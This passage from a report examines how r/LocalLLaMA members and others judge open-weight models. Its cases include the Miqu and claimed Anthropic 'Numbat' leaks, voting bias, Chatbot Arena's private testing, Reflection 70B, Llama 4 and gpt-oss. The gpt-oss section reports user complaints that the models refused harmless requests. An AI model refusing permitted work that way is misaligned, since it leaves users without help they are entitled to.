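wolfram credited Mistral, recommended its official models and joked that nobody should use this one. wolfram also argued that machines produce weights, that nobody can hold copyright in them, and that anyone who has the files may therefore use them freely. The ethical part of the argument was that models learn from everyone's writing and should be available to everyone. The legal part is too confident. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, and contracts and trade-secret law may apply even if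 it doesn't. Meta's license for Llama 2 adds another complication, because Mistral had built the model on Llama 2. Mistral's decision to leave the files alone was not a license either, so a business that used Miqu took a risk that a hobbyist could more easily ignore.

### Numbat

burner22, in *numbat*, a Hugging Face page that was online by November 1, 2026, presented a much larger set of files as a leak from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to burner22, they were a copy of the company's next major model from late in its pretraining, with about 14 trillion parameters. Like Mixtral it was supposed to be a mixture of experts, but with 1,224 experts instead of 8.

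The page lists reasons to believe this, all of them weak. The first is that "numbat" appears as the codename of an unreleased model in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic accidentally published that code, as Nolan (2026) reported on March 31 in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, so any name in it had been public for seven months. burner22 also wrote that the design matches what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, but Anthropic had published no design to compare it with.

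The remaining reasons are that the files' sizes, indexes and number formats all agree with one another, but a correct conversion program would produce that agreement from any numbers, including random ones. According to burner22, Anthropic's testers stored the model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, to run it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. That is possible, since software can convert weights as it loads them, but it is a slightly odd choice.

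The parameter count looks like a mistake but may not be one. Hugging Face's automatic count on the page was 6.8 trillion, less than half of what burner22 claimed. Packing could explain the difference by itself. Two 4-bit weights fit into one byte, and a program that counts each byte as one parameter finds only half of them:

6.8 trillion bytes × 2 weights per byte = 13.6 trillion weights

That rounds to 14 trillion. The page also lists U8, a one-byte format, among the types of data in the files, as one would expect with packed weights. The total size provides a second check. NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, so the average is 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per weight:

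13.6 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 7.65 trillion bytes, or 7.65 TB

burner22 gave the total as 7.72 TB, a difference of about 1 percent. This works if nearly all the weights are 4-bit and Hugging Face's count leaves out the scaling factors. If the count includes them, the same figures imply only 11 to 12 trillion parameters.

The arithmetic answers one objection to Numbat but is not evidence that anyone trained the model. *leviathan 19t*, a joke model on Hugging Face, has about 19 trillion 4-bit parameters and 9.5 TB of files, and every byte is zero. Hugging Face recognizes repeated data and transfers it only once, so the upload took a few hundred kilobytes. In *Spam*, Anuragog311 complained that a similar upload was wasting thousands of gigabytes. The maker of that upload replied that the files appeared to be nearly 10 TB but took up only 28 MB on Hugging Face's servers. A size listed on a Hugging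 Face page is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the Llama 3.1 download was.

People could test Miqu at home within hours, but they can't do the same with Numbat, because holding its 7.72 TB would take 322 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Someone could examine a single file for patterns that trained weights have and random numbers lack. This could expose a crude fake, but finding the patterns would show only that somebody had trained a model, not that Anthropic had. Using burner22's loading program also means running code from an anonymous stranger.

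burner22 declined to say how the files had been obtained and answered the question of whether they were real with "Yes." The dispute has no known resolution. Anthropic is not known to have confirmed or denied the claim, and there is no sign that r/LocalLLaMA helped to test it.

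## How reposts and user tests shape a model's reputation

A new model can gain or lose a reputation on r/LocalLLaMA within a few days. Someone posts a link or a test score, and the title and first votes shape what other members expect. Members then try their own prompts, either on a downloaded copy or through a company that hosts the model. Some of those copies are faulty, which makes the model look worse than it is. By the time they are fixed, fewer people may be paying attention, and newsletters may have repeated the first verdict.

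### The effect of early votes

Ordinary voting records can't show whether early votes influence later ones, because a post with a high score may simply be good. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor addressed this problem with an experiment, published in *Science* in 2013, that covered 101,281 comments on a news site over five months. They raised or lowered the starting ratings of randomly chosen comments and compared them with comments they had left alone.

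A comment whose rating had been raised was 32 percent more likely to get an up-vote from the next person who saw it, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. If 5 in 100 viewers would normally have up-voted it, about 6.6 in 100 did after the change. Its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Lowering a rating had no such lasting effect, because up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it roughly canceled out the extra down-votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the changes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least some people must have changed how they voted.

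The site was apparently not Reddit. The researchers could not name it for legal reasons, and Aral said only that it worked like Reddit and similar sites. Raised ratings climbed further on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT, the closest category to a forum about language models. The 25 percent figure therefore can't be applied to r/LocalLLaMA. Early votes could still matter there in another way, because more people see high-scoring posts.

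### How members test models

Lee and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of the forum's discussions. They used software to sort their 52,518 posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 that suited their questions, and chose from the most-commented posts in each. That left 134 posts (124 elsewhere in the paper) for close reading, 79 of them about building and testing things. One researcher labeled all the material by theme, and the team met regularly to discuss the labels.

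When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members often asked whether the poster had picked only the favorable tests. Others reported that a highly praised model had failed on their own prompts. The original poster usually responded by running more tests or releasing an improved version.

Members also pooled their tests of quantized models. One person would compare a few versions, and others would add results for 8, 6, 5 or 4 bits per weight. In one comparison of Llama 3 copies, the 4-bit version beat the 5-, 6- and 8-bit ones. Chance is the likely explanation, since rounding more heavily should not improve a model. Other members then wrote scripts that automated the tests and checked whether the differences were statistically significant.

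The study shows that members do this kind of checking, but not how often it works. Choosing threads with many comments favors disputes and could miss false claims that nobody challenged. A second coder might have labeled some of the material differently. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether posts changed a model's downloads or reputation. Their sample included 5,647 commenters, about 9 percent of everyone who commented in the full collection, and at least half of them wrote only one comment in it. The forum's apparent opinion of a model may come from a fairly small group.

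### Why people came to trust the comments

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA. Lee and colleagues cite the remark as a sign that industry leaders trust the forum.

Karpathy's view made sense at the time. A standard benchmark has fixed questions, which can end up in a model's training data, and the model's developer decides which results to publish. Forum members write their own questions and have no obvious reason to hide a bad result. Chatbot Arena has some of the same advantages, because it ranks models through contests in which users write the prompts and vote on the answers.

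*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported serious problems with that ranking. The study covered about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing this many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. In reality some versions would be better than others, so part of the gain could be genuine, but someone who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

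The Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't answer the main complaint, because a company can still use private scores to choose which version to release. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove the part of the score that came from luck, but they would not correct for a version that suits the Arena's voters. According to Willison, those voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

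Singh and colleagues also found that models with closed weights received 61.4 percent of the Arena's data, which developers can use for training. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and their main finding about private testing does not depend on their motives.

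Karpathy responded by suggesting another source, the rankings on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to companies hosting different models. OpenRouter ranks models by how much its customers use them, so a high position reflects price as well as quality. The study weakened the case for one of the two evaluations Karpathy had trusted in 2023, but it did not make the forum's comments more accurate.

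### Weaknesses of user tests

Most members try only a few prompts, so chance has a large effect on their results. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the problems people might reasonably give it, and each tester picks ten at random. About one tester in six will see it solve four or fewer, and about one in six will see it solve eight or more. These testers could honestly report opposite impressions of the same model. Goedecke argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that quick trials with trick questions reveal little, and that the only reliable test is to use a model for real work.

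Testers on r/LocalLLaMA usually know which model they are using. Someone who has just read that a model is excellent may forgive a mistake that they would hold against a less popular model. Chatbot Arena avoids this by hiding the models' names until after users vote.

Hardware limits also make user tests harder to interpret. Most members can run only a quantized copy of a large model, and a bad result may come from the quantization. Faulty software or wrong settings can also cause bad results, as happened with the first Mixtral. Such problems were still a common complaint in spring 2026, according to The Lurk Report's *Local LLMs are ready for real work. The trust model is not*. When one member gave up on local models for coding, a reply asked for the hardware, settings and tools, which the post had left out. Another member agreed with the post and said that the forum had created unrealistic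 expectations.

Members also share some tastes that other users may not have. In the threads that Lee and colleagues read, many members disliked models that refuse requests, and some wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play. A model that often refuses requests may get harsh reviews on the forum and still suit a company that needs contracts summarized.

Undisclosed promotion is the hardest of these problems to detect. Many members sell fine-tuned models or services based on open models, and readers usually can't tell whether a reviewer has money at stake. Aral warned that marketers could exploit the effect of early votes by making something look popular. The forum's limit on self-promotion works best against people who promote their products openly. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much hidden promotion goes undetected.

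### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said had learned to check its own reasoning before answering. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* recounts that Shumer called it "the world's top open-source model" and said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

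The first reactions to Reflection 70B were mostly good. AI News' *Reflection 70B, by Matt from IT Department* (2024) made the model its main story and described the criticisms as "few and mostly not fatal". As evidence, it cited reports on r/LocalLLaMA that even 4-bit copies were doing well. A popular thread there announced the first independent benchmark, a programming test on which Reflection scored 50 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for the Llama model it was based on.

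Some members were already skeptical. AI News quoted one who found the model far behind Llama at summarizing, and another who said that without the instructions Shumer recommended, the model was no better than Llama 3.1. AI News also noted that Shumer had not disclosed his investment in Glaive, the company that supplied the training data.

Reflection's reported score of 99.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, looked too high because more than 1 percent of the official answers are wrong. A model could score that high by memorizing the official answers, so one tester tried five problems whose official answers are wrong. Reflection solved them correctly, which suggested that it had not memorized the answers.

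On September 7 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection did no better on MMLU than Llama 3 70B, and clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when the weights were uploaded. Artificial Analysis then tested a version running on a private service. That version performed better but still below the original claims, and the company said it could not verify which model it was testing, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024).

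Users suspected that the service was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they asked the service what model it was, it sometimes answered that it was Claude. That is weak evidence, because a model trained on Claude's answers might say the same. But users also found that it skipped the word "Claude" in some answers and seemed to divide text into tokens differently from Llama. Those are better clues, since a fine-tuned Llama would normally divide text as Llama does.

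A thread on r/LocalLLaMA announced in capitals that the official Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B service was confirmed to be using Claude. AI News' *AIPhone 16 the Visual Intelligence Phone* (2024) repeated this as fact in a machine-written summary. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive, who ran the service, denied using Claude. On Hugging Face, one user complained that nobody on r/LocalLLaMA was running the downloaded model and posting the results. Enigrand (2024) replied in *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5* that the threads were about the official service. Both kinds of test were useful, but testing the downloaded weights could not show what was running on the service.

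The scores that AI News and its earlier issue recorded show how much attention each stage got:

| r/LocalLLaMA thread | Period covered by the issue | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First independent benchmark shows "very good gains" | September 5–6 | 275 | 115 |
| Official service "confirmed" to be Claude | September 6–9 | 278 | 168 |
| Joke about Anthropic watching Shumer's requests | September 6–9 | 442 | 17 |
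| Lessons learned from Reflection | September 6–9 | 114 | 51 |
| Supposed new weights | September 6–9 | 67 | 77 |

The accusation got about as much attention as the early praise, so in this case the bad news reached a large audience. The supposed fix got much less attention, and the joke got the highest score. The threads were probably different ages when the newsletter recorded them, so small differences in score mean little.

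Shumer apologized on September 10 for getting ahead of himself. In a report about three weeks later, Chaudhary attributed some of the high scores to a bug in the testing code. His corrected figures were 95.2 percent on GSM8K and 70.8 percent on MATH, a harder mathematics test, down from the 79.7 percent originally claimed for MATH. The MMLU score rose from 89.9 to 90.9 percent. If he was right, the skeptics were right to suspect the GSM8K score, but it was inflated by a bug rather than by memorized answers.

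Chaudhary also released the training data and code, and again denied using Claude. Members of r/LocalLLaMA were not satisfied, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). One pointed out that Chaudhary had had time to train a new model that would also call itself Claude. Another found many copies of the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training data, which suggested that much of the data came from ChatGPT. Neither point proves that the service used Claude, but the evidence against the original scores is much stronger, because Chaudhary himself could not reproduce them.

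### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 over a weekend in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable weights were for a different version. Meta had technically disclosed this, but a reader could easily have assumed the rating applied to the public model.

Users soon noticed the difference, and the Arena published the contests behind the rating. AI News reported that the public version also did badly on independent tests such as Aider, which measures code editing. When the Arena removed the special version from its ranking, the public version was in 32nd place. A thread about this on r/LocalLLaMA had 23 comments and a score of 163 when AI News summarized it.

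Some of the early complaints may have been about faulty setups. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* notes that companies hosting the model still had problems to fix at launch. But faulty setups can't explain the gap in the Arena ranking, because Meta had entered a different model.

An anonymous post on Chinese social media accused Meta's leaders of wanting the Llama 4 team to train on benchmark test data, which would make the scores almost meaningless. The writer claimed to have worked on the model and to have resigned over this. Meta's leadership categorically denied the accusation, and nobody has produced evidence for it. The post also claimed that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for similar reasons. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* points out that Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, had announced her departure on April 1, but warns that the post may be bait.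 Her departure was already public, so anyone could have added it to make a false story more believable.

Later statements from Meta support the complaint about the special version. In a podcast that Willison (2025) quoted on May 1, Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to top the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. That practice is misleading, but it differs from training on the answers, so LeCun's account does not confirm the anonymous post.

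### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose details had leaked shortly before their launch in August 2025, got a divided reception. The blogger thezvi collected reactions from the first few days, mostly from X, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. One programmer found the larger model clearly smarter than the Chinese models Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, but warned that early impressions don't always last. Others thought OpenAI had trained the models to do well on benchmarks at the expense of everything else. Many complained that the models refused harmless requests and knew little about the world.

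The last complaint had some numbers behind it, but one popular version exaggerated it. A Hugging Face user wrote that gpt-oss had about ten times less broad knowledge than Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. The user cited scores of 6.7 for gpt-oss and 10 to 12 for the other two on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That is a real weakness, but gpt-oss still scored more than half as high as the others. The user argued that the test understated the problem because it includes many science questions, which gpt-oss answers relatively well, but gave no measurement for the non-science questions.

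Faulty hosting also affected the early results. Havard Ihle used OpenRouter to run both models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. He first let OpenRouter choose the hosting company, mostly Groq, and then used Fireworks.

| Hosting company | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by OpenRouter, mostly Groq | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Fireworks | 40.2% | 35.9% |

Changing the host made about as much difference as changing the model. The smaller model on Fireworks scored slightly higher than the larger one did on the first setup. Someone who compared the two models without checking the host could have concluded that the extra 100 billion parameters did not help.

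Ihle's second result shows that a better setup can improve a first impression, but it doesn't address the complaints about refusals and missing knowledge. thezvi thought the models were good at reasoning but doubted that many people would use them, and planned to check again after more people had set them up properly. It is unclear whether opinion on r/LocalLLaMA improved after that.
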